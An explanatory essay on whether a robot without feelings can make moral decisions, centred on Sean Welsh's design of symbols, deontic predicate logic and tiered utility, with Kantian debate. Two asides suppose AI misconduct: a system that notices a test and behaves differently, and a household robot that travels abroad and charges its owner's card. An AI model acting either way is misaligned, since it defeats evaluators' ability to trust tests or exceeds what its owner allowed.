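# Moral decisions by robots that do not feel: rules, symbols and sensor data

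## The claim and the terms it uses

Machine ethics is the study of how a machine could itself make moral decisions. The larger, related field of robot ethics concerns how people should build and use machines. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2025) describes machine ethics as basic research by a very small community of scholars, and in July 2025 he knew of no ethical robot in real-world use.

Part of that research concerns whether a machine that feels nothing can make a moral decision. In *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI*, a short university textbook, Bartneck, Lütge and colleagues (2021) answer that it can. They say the main difference between people and machines in deciding moral questions is that machines do not have feelings in the way people do. Machines also lack moral intuition and "acculturation", the sense of right and wrong that a person absorbs by growing up in a society.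 Despite these gaps, they think a robot could make moral decisions by turning its sensor readings into symbols and applying moral rules to the symbols by computation. It would then act on the result. They call this a thought experiment rather than an engineering project, and for convenience they imagine a robot that has a human shape and can act roughly as a person can.

Sean Welsh, one of the four co-authors, contributed most to the design. He took a first degree in philosophy, wrote software for telephone companies and other firms, and then returned to philosophy for a doctorate at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. He worked out the design in two longer texts. In *Ethics and Security Automata*, Welsh (2018) asks whether robots could decide correctly when to use force on people, and the chapters follow the stages of a software project, from requirements through solution design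 to testing and production. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploratory moral code*, Welsh (2019) uses a programming method called test-driven development, in which the programmer first writes down the cases that the code must get right, then writes code until it passes them. Welsh's cases are moral ones, and his code consists of duties in logical form and a ranking of values for when duties conflict.

In the podcast interview *The Good Robot* (Bartneck, 2020), Welsh said that the code handled about 70 test cases, all in a "closed world" where someone has already represented every relevant fact. He guessed that a general solution would take 40 or 50 years and a huge research effort. Anyone can run the program to check the claim that, without feelings, it can reach the right answer in a limited set of prepared cases. But no number of passed test cases could alone establish the broader claim that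 nothing about morality requires feeling in principle.

### Symbols and the machines that process them

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of computation. Alan Turing described it in 1936 to make the idea of an "effective procedure" precise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains. The machine has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, the current state and the symbol being read determine, by a fixed table of rules, what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

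For example, suppose the tape holds a row of strokes and the head starts at the left end. The machine has two rules: if the head is on a stroke, it moves right; if it is on a blank, it prints a stroke and stops. This machine adds one to any number written in strokes. Neither rule specifies what the strokes count, so the machine would run in exactly the same way whether they stood for letters in a mailbag or human lives.

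Real computers look nothing like this, but according to the Church–Turing thesis, which Harvey Mudd College's *Turing Machines* sets out for students, any realistic model of general computation is equal in power to a Turing machine. Extra tapes, or a two-dimensional tape, add nothing to what the machine can compute. (It is a thesis and not a theorem because "realistic" has no formal definition.) A digital robot runs on a digital computer, so a Turing machine with enough tape and time could do whatever the robot's software does, whether that software uses hand-written rules or a neural network that has learned from examples. Welsh has this in mind when he remarks that self-driving cars have a "sort of hollowness" and are "just shuffling symbols". The thesis is only about which results a machine can compute, not whether any computation comes with feeling, so Welsh's hollowness is a further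 claim.

"Symbol" has a wide and a narrow sense, which are easy to confuse. In the wide sense, every digital machine manipulates symbols, because ones and zeros are symbols. In the narrow sense, a symbol is something like a word inside the machine, such as "Apple" for an apple, and many robots don't use symbols of this kind. Bartneck and colleagues point out that people can read word-like symbols, but that these symbols have no precise connection to the robot's sensors. Other kinds of internal representation fit the sensors better but are hard for people to understand. Welsh's design needs symbols in the narrow sense, since its moral rules have to refer to things like vehicles, people and dangers.

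Roboticists often describe how a robot works as a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. The robot first gathers data about its surroundings. This is difficult because, for example, colours shift in a camera image when the light changes, and laser scanners do not detect glass reliably. The robot then plans, using this data and its existing knowledge to choose the next step towards a goal. Finally it acts, which requires knowledge of its own body, including which joints to move and how far. The action changes the scene, and the robot senses again. In the ethical robot, moral reasoning belongs to the planning stage. A component that Bartneck and colleagues call moral cognition receives symbols from the sensing stage and determines what the robot should do.

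In the robot design, *symbol grounding* means converting raw data, such as pixels and distances, into symbolic statements such as "this car is speeding". The textbook assumes that this conversion works. Philosophers also use the phrase for a deeper problem, which is how a symbol comes to mean anything to the system that uses it. A working converter may or may not solve that problem.

### What the robot lacks

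"Feeling" here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. A machine can hold information about feelings without having any. A hospital robot might store the fact that a patient's pain is seven out of ten and fetch a nurse because of it, without needing to feel anything itself. Bartneck and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no one yet supposed computers could feel. Even then, some researchers worried about the prospect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* mentions calls for a moratorium on building machines that might be conscious, on the grounds that their makers would have obligations to them. The design does not depend on the outcome of that debate, because none of its steps requires the robot to feel.

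A moral intuition is a moral judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Welsh gives the example of a sick man in bed who cannot get to the toilet. People know without thinking about it that the robot should empty his bedpan. The robot has to work this out, so a programmer must spell out why emptying the pan is good and what bad consequences follow from leaving it. Bartneck and colleagues note that people often call human intuition a "black box", since no one fully understands how humans reach moral decisions. That makes intuition hard to copy. Welsh has a more practical remedy for the robot's lack of acculturation, which he takes from commercial software. He would ship the robot with the law of the land and then adjust it for local custom, so that it could serve pork in one house but never in a rabbi's.

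Welsh admits that the losses are not small. He told Bartneck that pleasure and pain play a large part in how people judge what is reasonable, and that robots have no circuits for either. Disgust and anger matter too. All of this would have to be put into the robot in some other form.

The word "empathy" has several meanings. Spaulding, Svetlova and Read, in *The Nature of Empathy*, list feeling what another person feels, feeling bad for someone who suffers, and understanding what another person feels, among others. Only two kinds are needed here, and *Varieties of Empathy and Moral Agency* (Aaltola, 2013) discusses both. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels, and affective empathy is feeling something in response. A skilled torturer might have plenty of cognitive empathy, which is one reason to distinguish the two. Bartneck and colleagues' statement that a robot has no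 empathy is plainly true of affective empathy if the robot feels nothing. It is much less obviously true of cognitive empathy, since a machine might infer from a face or a voice that someone is frightened.

### Agents and patients

A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and a moral patient can be wronged. Most adults are both. An animal that feels pain but cannot make justified choices is only a patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on AI, philosophers normally take every agent to be a patient as well. The robot in Welsh's design would decide moral questions, but nothing anyone did to it could hurt it. Anyone who thinks that agents must also be patients therefore has a reason to deny that the robot is a moral agent, however it is programmed.

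"Agent" itself covers a wide range of things. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorts machines as follows:

- An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar qualify, because they reduce the demand for child jockeys.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, and it often limits what a customer can withdraw in a day.
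- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information about a situation, reason about what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's illustration comes from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
- A *full ethical agent* does all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about things). A normal adult human is the standard case.

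Welsh's robot is an explicit agent, or an attempt at one. It stores its duties as statements and derives an action from them, whereas the cash machine only has a daily limit. Moor says that explicit agents act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. He recommends them as the research target because they are interesting enough to be worth building and not so sophisticated that they might never exist.

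The typology remains in use; Czyszczoń (2025) has re-examined it against the European Union's AI Act. But the middle ground Moor recommends can be criticised from both sides. According to the Stanford entry, it is doubtful that "machine ethics" is a consistent notion, because weak versions attribute an ethics to things that nobody would normally say have one, and strong versions may describe machines that do not exist. A defender of Welsh's design has to show that explicit agents are more than elaborate cash machines without implying that they are full agents.

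### Three questions

Arguments about such robots often run together three questions that have separate answers.

The question *Is the act right?* concerns what the robot does, whatever goes on inside it. Welsh says he does not care whether a robot or a human performs the act. A robot that brings coffee when its owner asked for tea has done a minor wrong.

*Does the robot judge?* The answer depends on whether the process that led to the robot's act counts as moral judgement. Whether the act was right does not settle this. A cash machine that pays out the correct sum acts rightly, but no one thinks it has judged anything, and a juror can judge carefully and still reach the wrong verdict.

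Being able to make a moral judgement is also different from being responsible for acting on it. A small child may judge that a playmate cheated, but few adults would hold the child fully responsible for acting on that judgement. Bartneck and colleagues observe that many writers include both moral decision-making and responsibility in a single definition of an ethical agent, but Welsh keeps them separate. He calls his robot "a puppet on a string" and places the responsibility with himself or the company that hires him. In his view, a robot could not be responsible for anything until it had feelings, interests and a conscious self.

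Most of the disagreement is over judgement, and some of it comes from Welsh's starting definition of ethics as the classification of actions and states as right or wrong. By that definition, even a robot that stacks the dishwasher makes "a little ethical decision", and a machine that classifies correctly, for reasons it can represent, has done everything a moral decision involves. Someone who thinks that judging an act wrong involves more than putting it in the right category will object that the definition leaves out what is in dispute.

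There are three competing views. Welsh and Moor hold that a moral decision requires adequate information and sound processing, but not feeling. Sullins (2006) takes a similar position in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, arguing that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. Their opponents hold that a machine without feeling can only imitate moral judgement. These opponents include the sentimentalists Aaltola discusses, who consider empathy a condition of moral agency. Others take a middle position and argue that robots need working equivalents of emotion and empathy, meaning internal states that steer behaviour as emotions do, whether or not the robot feels them.

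## How a robot gets from sensor readings to a duty and an action

Between sensing and acting, the robot uses rules to work out its duties and compares values if those duties clash. Bartneck and colleagues illustrate this with short cases about a speeding car, a toddler in a stream and a truck full of letters. The simplest version of the design fails in the truck case, but a more elaborate version in Welsh's thesis handles it correctly.

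### From sensor readings to symbols

The symbols must stand for objects and events, for their properties, and for the relations between them. Suppose a robot on its way to post a letter sees a toddler slip into a stream. In the notation of predicate logic, its software might produce statements like these:

- Toddler(t) and Waterproof(r) give properties of two objects, the child t and the robot r.
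- In(t, s) and Carrying(r, l) give relations: the toddler is in the stream s, and the robot is carrying the letter l.
- Fell(t, s) records an event.

The textbook takes this conversion for granted, but Welsh thinks it accounts for most of the difficulty with self-driving cars. He told Bartneck that the ethics of driving amounts to avoiding collisions and getting from A to B, and that hardly anyone disputes the rules of the road. They discussed a crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. As the car got closer and its data changed, the software kept reclassifying what was ahead. Welsh considers this a sensing problem rather than a moral one, because he supposes the car would have braked if the software had classified the object as a human with enough confidence.

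That is only partly right, because someone had to choose how confident the car must be before it brakes. A car that brakes for every uncertain object would hardly move, and sudden braking can itself cause accidents, so the engineers allowed for some uncertainty. Bartneck called choosing this threshold a very dangerous decision. Welsh described it as a tuning problem, but also said that classifying something as a human or a balloon becomes a moral matter when the car is about to hit it. So designing the sensing stage already involves some moral choices, before the robot applies any moral rule.

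### The speeding ticket

The simplest of the textbook's cases is a robot that issues tickets to speeding cars. It needs only two symbols, one for the vehicle (the number plate will do) and one for whether the vehicle was speeding. Bartneck and colleagues give it a single rule: if a driver is speeding, the robot must issue that driver a ticket. With u for the robot and c for a car that has just gone past, the reasoning takes four lines:

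1. ∀x (Speeding(x) → Duty(u, ticket(x))). This is the rule. It reads "for every x, if x is speeding, then u has a duty to ticket x".
2. Speeding(c). This comes from the sensors.
3. Speeding(c) → Duty(u, ticket(c)). This is line 1 with c in place of x.
4. Duty(u, ticket(c)). This follows from lines 2 and 3.

A computer can do all this by matching patterns. If lines 1 and 2 are true, line 4 must be true, but logic does not guarantee that lines 1 and 2 are true. If the radar measures the car's speed incorrectly, the robot will validly derive a duty it does not have.

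A number plate identifies a car, but the ticket goes to the driver, so a working system would need another rule to connect them, perhaps one that treats the registered owner as the driver unless someone shows otherwise. Under the rule as written, the robot would also ticket an ambulance on its way to a heart attack. A programmer could add an exception for ambulances, or give the robot a second duty not to penalise emergency services and a way to weigh the two duties.

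Rules can have more than one trigger. Bartneck (2021), in *The Laws Of Robotics*, asked Welsh what a robot should do if its owner orders an alcoholic drink and the owner's partner tells it not to pour one. Welsh thought this fairly straightforward, provided the robot has working symbols for "minor", "intoxicated" and "disorderly". If any one of these is true of a person, the robot does not serve that person:

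∀x ((Minor(x) ∨ Intoxicated(x) ∨ Disorderly(x)) → Duty(u, refuse(x)))

The sign ∨ means "or". Applying the rule is far easier than working out from a camera and a microphone whether someone is drunk. Rules do not settle every dispute. Welsh said that if one passenger tells a car to go left and another tells it to go right, the car cannot decide whom to obey without more information. A designer could have the car do nothing or call for help when people disagree.

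### A logic without modal operators

Logicians who study obligation mostly use modal logic, which adds operators such as "necessarily" that apply to whole sentences. Deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, replaces "necessarily" with an operator O, so O(p) means "it is obligatory that p". Some versions also include a context. For example, *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), which describes a program that reasons from one version of Kant's moral rule, uses O{A|B} to mean that A is obligatory in context B.

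Welsh does not use these operators. His "deontic predicate logic" expresses duties with ordinary predicates, just as "Duty" in the ticket example is a predicate like "Speeding". Ordinary theorem-proving software can therefore process statements about duties. This approach also helps when duties conflict. In the best-known modal system, an obligation to do something contradicts an obligation not to do it, and the contradiction stops the reasoning. With ordinary predicates, the robot can have both duties at once, and the program can then choose between them.

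The drawback is that the logic has no built-in rules about duty. People assume that anyone who has a duty to do something is also permitted to do it, but Welsh's robot could not infer this from the word "Duty" alone. A programmer would have to add it as a separate rule.

### The toddler and the letter

The robot with the letter has a choice that any adult would find easy. The toddler was chasing a duck, the stream is a metre deep, and the robot is waterproof. Bartneck and colleagues note that the robot has no empathy or sense of emergency, so it needs rules to work out what a person would see at once.

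The robot also needs to know what causes what. If the toddler stays in the water, the toddler will drown. If the robot goes in, the toddler will live, but the robot may miss the post, which would make the letter a day late. Timing matters too, since the robot can post the letter later but can only rescue the toddler now.

Welsh represents causes with directed acyclic graphs, which are diagrams in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. A graph for this case would include these chains:

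- Robot walks on → toddler stays in the water → toddler drowns
- Robot walks on → letter catches the post → letter arrives on time
- Robot enters the water → toddler gets out → toddler lives
- Robot enters the water → letter misses the post → letter arrives a day late

The program follows the arrows to find the consequences of an action. Welsh holds that moral reasoning needs classification and evaluation as well as causation, and that similar graphs can represent all three. For example, a classification graph might lead from "toddler" to "human being" to "moral patient", and an evaluation graph from "drowns" to "loss of a basic physical need". Software can then turn the graphs into logical and mathematical statements.

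At this point the robot has two duties, to rescue the toddler and to post the letter, and it has to put one of them off. Bartneck and colleagues propose a scale for comparing the consequences. The simplest scale gives each outcome a number, called its utility. If a living toddler is worth 1,000,000 and a letter that arrives on time is worth 1, going into the water gains 1,000,000 and loses 1, so the robot goes in.

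Once the toddler is safely on the bank, the robot's next sensor readings will no longer contain the statement In(t, s), so the duty to rescue lapses. The duty to post the letter still stands, and the robot returns to it. The plan depends on this later action. Philosophers disagree about whether what someone ought to do now depends on what they will do later, and *Deontic Logic and Ethics* (Nair 2021) uses that debate to introduce several modal deontic logics. The debate matters less here than it would for a forgetful person, since a programmer can make sure that the robot keeps a list of the duties it has put off. Even if the robot never posted the letter, that would be a much smaller loss than the child's death.

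### The truck

Now suppose the robot is driving a truck to the post office with 1,000,001 letters on board, and it again sees a toddler fall into a stream. Each letter is worth 1 point if it arrives on time, and the toddler's life is still worth 1,000,000. Stopping would gain 1,000,000 points and lose 1,000,001, so the robot drives on.

Bartneck and colleagues offer this as a warning against simply assigning utilities to outcomes. If the robot adds everything up on one scale, enough trivial benefits will outweigh any finite loss. Raising the toddler's value to ten million would not help, because the same thing happens when the truck holds 10,000,001 letters. An infinite value does not work either. Two times infinity is no greater than infinity, so the robot would have no reason to save two toddlers rather than one.

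### Duties in tiers

Welsh keeps both the duties and the numbers but combines them differently. His robot starts from "reactive duties", which resemble the prima facie duties of the philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Someone who has promised to post a letter has a duty to post it, but the duty to save a drowning child outweighs it. Ross had no formula for deciding which duty is weightier and relied on the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people. Since a robot has no such convictions, Welsh has it calculate its duty all things considered, in a stage he calls "deliberative".

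The calculation ranks the options by a relation written ≻, meaning "is better than". This ranking lies outside the logic: the logic derives the duties, and a separate procedure establishes that rescuing ≻ posting. To do that, the procedure refers to a "moral ontology", an organised account of what matters to people, which has six tiers:

1. Fairness
2. Autonomy
3. Basic physical needs
4. Basic social needs
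5. Exploration
6. Wants

Welsh calls the resulting measure "tiered utility". It combines "moral force", a simple and approximate utility like the numbers given to the toddler and the letters, with lexical priority, an idea he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which no amount of a lower value outweighs a higher one. The term "lexical" comes from dictionaries, where "azure" comes before "bad" because a comes before b, and later letters matter only when the first letters are the same. The most natural reading is that the tiers run from highest to lowest in the order above, and that moral force decides between options within a tier.

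Under this scheme, the truck stops. Staying alive is a basic physical need, while getting the post on time is a want, or at most a social need. If the options tie on fairness and autonomy, the program compares them on basic physical needs, where stopping scores 1,000,000 and driving on scores 0. The comparison ends there, before the program considers the letters, so even a billion letters would not change the result.

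The upper tiers may also help with a well-known puzzle. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In Hospital, a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five. Most people would divert the trolley, but few would let the surgeon operate. Welsh told Bartneck that the main difference is risk. He treats the people on the tracks as having accepted some risk, whereas the surgeon's victim accepted none. He said that "innocence" is difficult to define for a machine, but a program can at least use a true-or-false answer to whether someone assumed a risk. If that answer counts under fairness or autonomy, the surgeon's plan fails at a high tier, before the program compares the number of lives. In Switch the high tiers tie, so the program compares the numbers and diverts the trolley to save the five.

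### Problems with strict priority

Tiers prevent values from being added across tiers, but values within a tier still add up. Suppose the truck carries 1,000,001 sandwiches for people who have missed lunch. Food is a basic physical need, so the sandwiches are in the same tier as the toddler's survival, and if each is worth 1, the toddler loses by one point again. Welsh could divide the tier further and rank survival above relief from hunger. But each division adds another strict boundary, and strict boundaries have their own problem.

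The problem appears once the robot has to deal with risks. The following example and its figures are invented for this report. A delivery robot carrying 10,000 letters can take a short road and deliver them all on time, or a long road and deliver them all a day late. The short road has more pedestrians, which raises the chance that the robot will kill someone by one in a billion. As before, let a life be worth 1,000,000 and a letter delivered on time be worth 1. Let a risk count as its probability times the value at stake.

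| | Short road | Long road |
|---|---|---|
| Basic physical needs (added risk to life) | −0.001 | 0 |
| Wants (letters on time) | +10,000 | 0 |
| Total by plain addition | +9,999.999 | 0 |
| Choice under strict priority | | Chosen |

Plain addition favours the short road, which any postal service would also choose. Strict priority favours the long road, even if the robot is carrying ten billion letters, because −0.001 is worse than 0 on basic physical needs and nothing ranked lower can make up for it. Moving usually creates slightly more danger than staying parked, so strict priority would keep the robot parked unless its errand served something ranked at least as high as physical needs.

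The order of the tiers raises a similar difficulty. If fairness always comes before physical needs, avoiding a slight unfairness should matter more than saving a life. For example, a robot might be able to save an injured man only by taking him ahead of a queue of people with sprained ankles. Welsh could answer that this is not unfair, because fairness lets urgent cases go first. That seems right, but it means whoever defines "fairness" for the robot has already had to weigh the man's life against the others' wait.

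The abstract of Welsh's thesis mentions a "floor constraint", which he takes from the same Rawlsian tradition as lexical priority, but does not define it. In discussions of Rawls, a floor is usually a guaranteed minimum that nobody may fall below, whatever others would gain. Such a floor would not help with small risks, because it protects the pedestrian, who already had complete protection, and not the people waiting for letters. A minimum size of risk would work better. If the robot ignored any risk below one in ten million, the two roads would tie on physical needs and the robot would choose between them based on the letters. Welsh calls moral force approximate, which might allow this kind of rounding. But small risks add up. Over ten billion trips, an added risk of one in a billion per trip would kill about ten people, and a robot that rounded each risk down to zero would never take those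 deaths into account.

The moral theory that Welsh builds around the code offers a more promising answer. He calls it "triple theory ++", after Derek Parfit's attempt to unite Kant's ethics with consequentialism and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Scanlon's part tests an action by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. To make this test more definite, Welsh adds a "local veil of ignorance" from Rawls, along with lexical priority and the floor constraint. Behind a veil of ignorance, people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who might be either the pedestrian or a person waiting for a letter would probably accept a one-in-a-billion risk to have a working postal service.

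But that person would be accepting a risk to life for convenience, which strict priority forbids, so the veil of ignorance and lexical priority give opposite answers here. Nothing in the abstract settles which should prevail, unless the floor constraint is a threshold for risk. The sensible fix is probably to treat the tiers as strict for large and likely harms and allow trade-offs when the risks are very small, though this would bring back some of the weighing that the tiers were meant to replace.

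Strict priority could also make a robot far too demanding. In *The Laws Of Robotics*, Welsh told Bartneck about Peter Singer's argument that anyone who ought to rescue a drowning child nearby also ought to give money to save distant ones. Welsh considers this conclusion too demanding, and imagines a household robot that goes to Africa to rescue children and charges the trip to its owner's card. He presents this as an objection to utilitarianism, but it applies at least as strongly to his own tiers, because there is always someone somewhere whose physical needs outrank clean laundry. His answer is to give a robot servant, unlike a robot citizen, a restricted range of concerns. That could work, but the restriction has to come from outside the ranking of values, and it must be loose enough that the robot still stops for the toddler.

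### Writing the tests first

In the test-driven method Welsh used, each new test fails at first because the code to pass it does not exist yet. The programmer adds enough code to pass it, then reruns all the earlier tests to make sure they still pass.

The textbook's cases show how this works. Suppose that in the first test the robot must ticket a speeding car. A single if-then rule passes. In the next test, the robot must rescue the toddler before posting the letter. Rules alone fail because they produce two duties and no way of choosing between them, and adding utilities fixes that. Utilities then fail the truck case, which needs tiers to pass. Strict tiers would in turn fail the invented case of the two roads, so adding that case would require another revision of the design. Welsh's book on security robots progresses similarly, from tests of specific norms to knowledge representation,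 then to cases about physical needs, and then to cases about fairness and autonomy.

Test-driven development is attractive because nobody has to settle moral theory first. Bartneck and colleagues cite a survey of philosophers in which no major school of ethics had majority support, and they call this lack of agreement a fundamental problem for machine ethics. They suggest defining a machine's moral competence by its ability to pass test cases. People who disagree about why the robot should save the toddler can still agree that it should. Highstead, West and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada have adopted the method too, using it to design an artificial moral agent based on models of human cognition.

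*Automated Kantian Ethics* selects Kant's theory as the most natural to automate, not necessarily the best. It tests its program with general statements that should hold if the program is faithful to Kant, and a proof assistant called Isabelle searches for a proof of each statement or a counterexample. A proof covers every situation to which the statement applies, whereas each of Welsh's tests covers one. But the proofs only show that the program agrees with Kant. A Kantian program could pass them all and still do something that most people would consider wrong, which is the kind of failure that Welsh's cases would reveal.

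Welsh's code passed about 70 test cases, but that number means little by itself, because a simple list of those situations and their answers would also pass and would be no help with a new case. His program derives its answers from general duties and a ranking of values, so it could in principle handle a case that no one had prepared. The best evidence that it can would come from cases written by other people after the code was finished. Those people would also bring their own views about the correct answers. Welsh told Bartneck that the robot contains his own moral code and is a clone of part of his thinking. He used his own moral intuition, which the robot lacks, to decide which answers the tests would count as correct.

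### The closed world

Welsh calls the closed-world condition on his cases "all things represented". The program receives a report already in logical form, for example that the trolley cannot stop and that the robot can throw the switch. He told Bartneck that he could answer a moral question on those terms, but did not claim he could send a robot into the open world, where it might find "a trapeze and a spike" in place of a switch and a railway line. The condition also hides the problem of small risks, at least in a case like Switch, where it is certain from the description who will die.

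Programmers often use "closed-world assumption" in a more technical sense, to mean that whatever a database does not list as true counts as false. This saves them from having to list everything that a car is not. But if the ticketing robot has no record that car c is an ambulance, it will treat c as an ordinary car. Bartneck gives a more serious example from Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, in which one robot poisons an arrow without knowing that it is using poison, and another hands the arrow to a boy. This can happen without any mistake in reasoning, because the robots lack a fact and nothing in their knowledge indicates that it is missing.

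Bartneck asked whether a robot can make good decisions with limited knowledge. Welsh replied that robots "don't know what they don't know", and that this is a big problem in the real world. He pointed out that people have limited knowledge too, but they react to many dangers by instinct and learn from pain that hot things burn, without needing a rule.

More programming helps, but with diminishing returns. Welsh's rule of thumb for self-driving cars is that the first 20% of the code handles 80% of the traffic. A similar effort handles 80% of what is left, bringing the total to 96%, and another brings it to 99.2%. The remainder consists of rare events, such as a driver coming the wrong way up an expressway. A human driver sees that something strange is happening and pulls over. For a robot to do the same, its programmer would have to foresee the event or find a general way for the robot to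 recognise that its description of the world is no longer adequate.

### Why Welsh starts with the obvious

Research on machine ethics often concentrates on dilemmas. Welsh considers this a huge mistake and prefers to start with acts that nobody disputes, such as stacking the dishwasher after dinner. He told Bartneck that a rabbi, a priest, a guru and an imam would all approve. He thinks most everyday morality is equally uncontroversial, and that people overlook it because stories need conflict. Welsh, who once worked for an Australian politician, compared moral debate to question time in parliament. Someone who watched only question time would think politicians fight about everything, but he estimated that about 80% of government bills pass without an argument.

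Welsh also has practical reasons. Customers will buy a robot that does uncontroversial chores, and robots have to handle obvious cases before they attempt contentious ones. He hopes the work will also help people by forcing them to be clear about ideas such as needs and fairness. He wants them to agree on a specification for a moral robot before anyone tries to ship one.

He thinks a robot can decline to answer the hard questions. If a pregnant fifteen-year-old asks the household robot whether she should have an abortion, it could reply, like the butler in *The Remains of the Day*, that it regrets being unable to assist, and suggest that she talk to her mother.

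This is a reasonable policy for a product, but what is obvious to people may not be easy for a machine. Everyone agrees about the toddler, but the robot still needs causal knowledge, a ranking of values and reliable sensors to reach the same answer. Declining to answer also takes some moral knowledge. To pass the girl's question on, the robot would need to recognise that it is hard and know enough about her family to tell whether her mother is a safe person to ask.

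## The view that a moral decision needs no feeling

Several philosophers have argued directly that moral judgement needs no feeling in principle, a claim that passing test cases cannot establish. Their arguments start from what duty is, what an agent is, what reasoning consists of, or the damage that human feelings do. These arguments support different conclusions, so it matters which one a defender of the robot relies on.

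### Duty and rational beings

In 2018 the ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins criticised the whole project of building artificial moral agents. One of their complaints was that calling a machine "moral" invites people to believe it may care about them or have feelings. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, replied to them, with the contributors writing separately. One contributor, the philosopher Erica Neely, pointed out that ethical theories do not usually require the agent to feel anything. Utilitarianism tells agents to maximise utility, and virtue ethics tells them to cultivate certain traits. Neely allows that an ethics of care does involve feelings, but says that Kant's ethics "depends solely on rationality". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

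1. Moral requirements apply to rational beings because they are rational, whatever else they are like.
2. A being can be rational without being able to feel.
3. A machine could be rational in the relevant way.
4. So moral requirements could apply to a machine that feels nothing, and the machine could act on them.

Kant tests a principle by asking whether everyone could act on it. Suppose someone plans to borrow money on a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone in need did this, no one would believe such promises, and the plan would fail. None of these steps seems to require feeling, and the program in *Automated Kantian Ethics* already reasons from a version of this test. Neely has a future "true AI" in mind, and in 2019 she placed existing machines between that and a toaster.

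Kant's writings support her only in part. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man whose troubles have extinguished his sympathy for others. The man helps people anyway, because it is his duty, and Kant thinks this is the first time his help has real moral worth. But Kant also holds that people act on the moral law out of respect for it, and he describes respect as a feeling, though one that reason produces. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he adds that a human being with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead.

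A critic can therefore object that an unfeeling robot lacks respect for the moral law, the feeling that Kant thinks moves a person to do right. A defender can reply that, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant says only beings whose desires may conflict with the law feel this respect, since in other beings the law would have nothing to overcome. He calls a will that follows the law of its own accord "holy". Poulsen's co-author Alejandro Rosas thinks a machine could have such a will, because it need not share the human temptation to favour oneself, one's relatives or one's group.

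This reply works, but the defender has to give up the word "duty", because Kant held that "ought" does not apply to a holy will, which already does what it should. A harder problem, unrelated to feeling, is that Kant thought moral agents must be free, in the sense of giving the law to themselves. He compared a being whose every act follows from earlier causes to a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that moves by itself once wound up. Welsh's robot, which follows duties that Welsh wrote, looks a lot like one. Rosas expects human-level AI to be free in the "compatibilist" sense, in which an action can be free even though something caused it, but Kant dismissed that kind of freedom as a wretched subterfuge.

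Kant also distinguished between acting from duty and merely acting in line with it. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because cheating would lose him customers is merely acting in line with duty. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a being could act from duty without an inner life. They start from Rawls, who thought that citizens need a sense of justice, the ability to understand, apply and act from principles of justice. Rawls contrasted such citizens with people who comply only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar fault these people for being unreliable, whatever they feel. In their view, to act from a principle is to be disposed to keep to it in a wide range of circumstances, including those where breaking it would be to one's advantage.

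They add that nobody can prove more than this about people. Kant himself thought that experience could never make anyone certain that an act came from duty alone. Researchers could even test a machine more thoroughly than a person, for example by placing it in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, to see whether it keeps to the same principles. (They acknowledge that a clever system might notice the test and behave differently.)

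Reliability is not enough for moral decision-making, since a cash machine never breaks its daily limit for personal gain, yet it makes no moral decisions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also require the system to understand and apply moral principles, so their view depends mostly on whether a machine can understand them.

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2016) uses Kant to reach a less favourable conclusion, that "a fully moral and legal agent must care". Kant imagined a "kingdom of ends", in which rational beings together make the laws that regulate how they pursue their goals. MacIntosh grants that a machine might not need to feel sympathy, because a programmer could make it less likely to adopt a goal the more that goal would frustrate other people's. But he argues that if the machine cannot suffer when its own goals fail, nobody,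 including the machine, cares whether they succeed. Others then have no reason to accommodate it, and its opinion that something is worth doing is only information.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that an artist may be devoted to her work and indifferent to her own happiness, so her idea of a good life need not refer to her feelings. They argue that a machine's existence could likewise go well or badly by the standard of its own goals. The example shows that goals need not be about feelings. But the artist can still feel disappointed when a painting fails, so the example does not show that goals could matter to a being that has never felt anything.

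MacIntosh's objection is mainly about the machine's standing among other agents. He says an unfeeling robot might be fit to rule people but not to vote with them, because voters are supposed to represent their own interests as well as everyone else's. The Kantian argument therefore still gives some support to the claim that a machine could make moral judgments. It does not show that anyone could blame the machine, because Kant held that blame requires freedom.

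### Good and harm without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid questions about the mind altogether. They call their subject "mind-less morality", and their argument has these steps:

1. Anything that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable is an agent.
2. An agent is a moral agent if it can do moral good or evil.
3. Some artificial systems meet both conditions.
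4. So some artificial systems are moral agents, whether or not they have feelings or any other mental states.

In the first step, "interactive" means that a system changes its state in response to a stimulus, and "autonomous" means that it can also change its state without one. "Adaptable" means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

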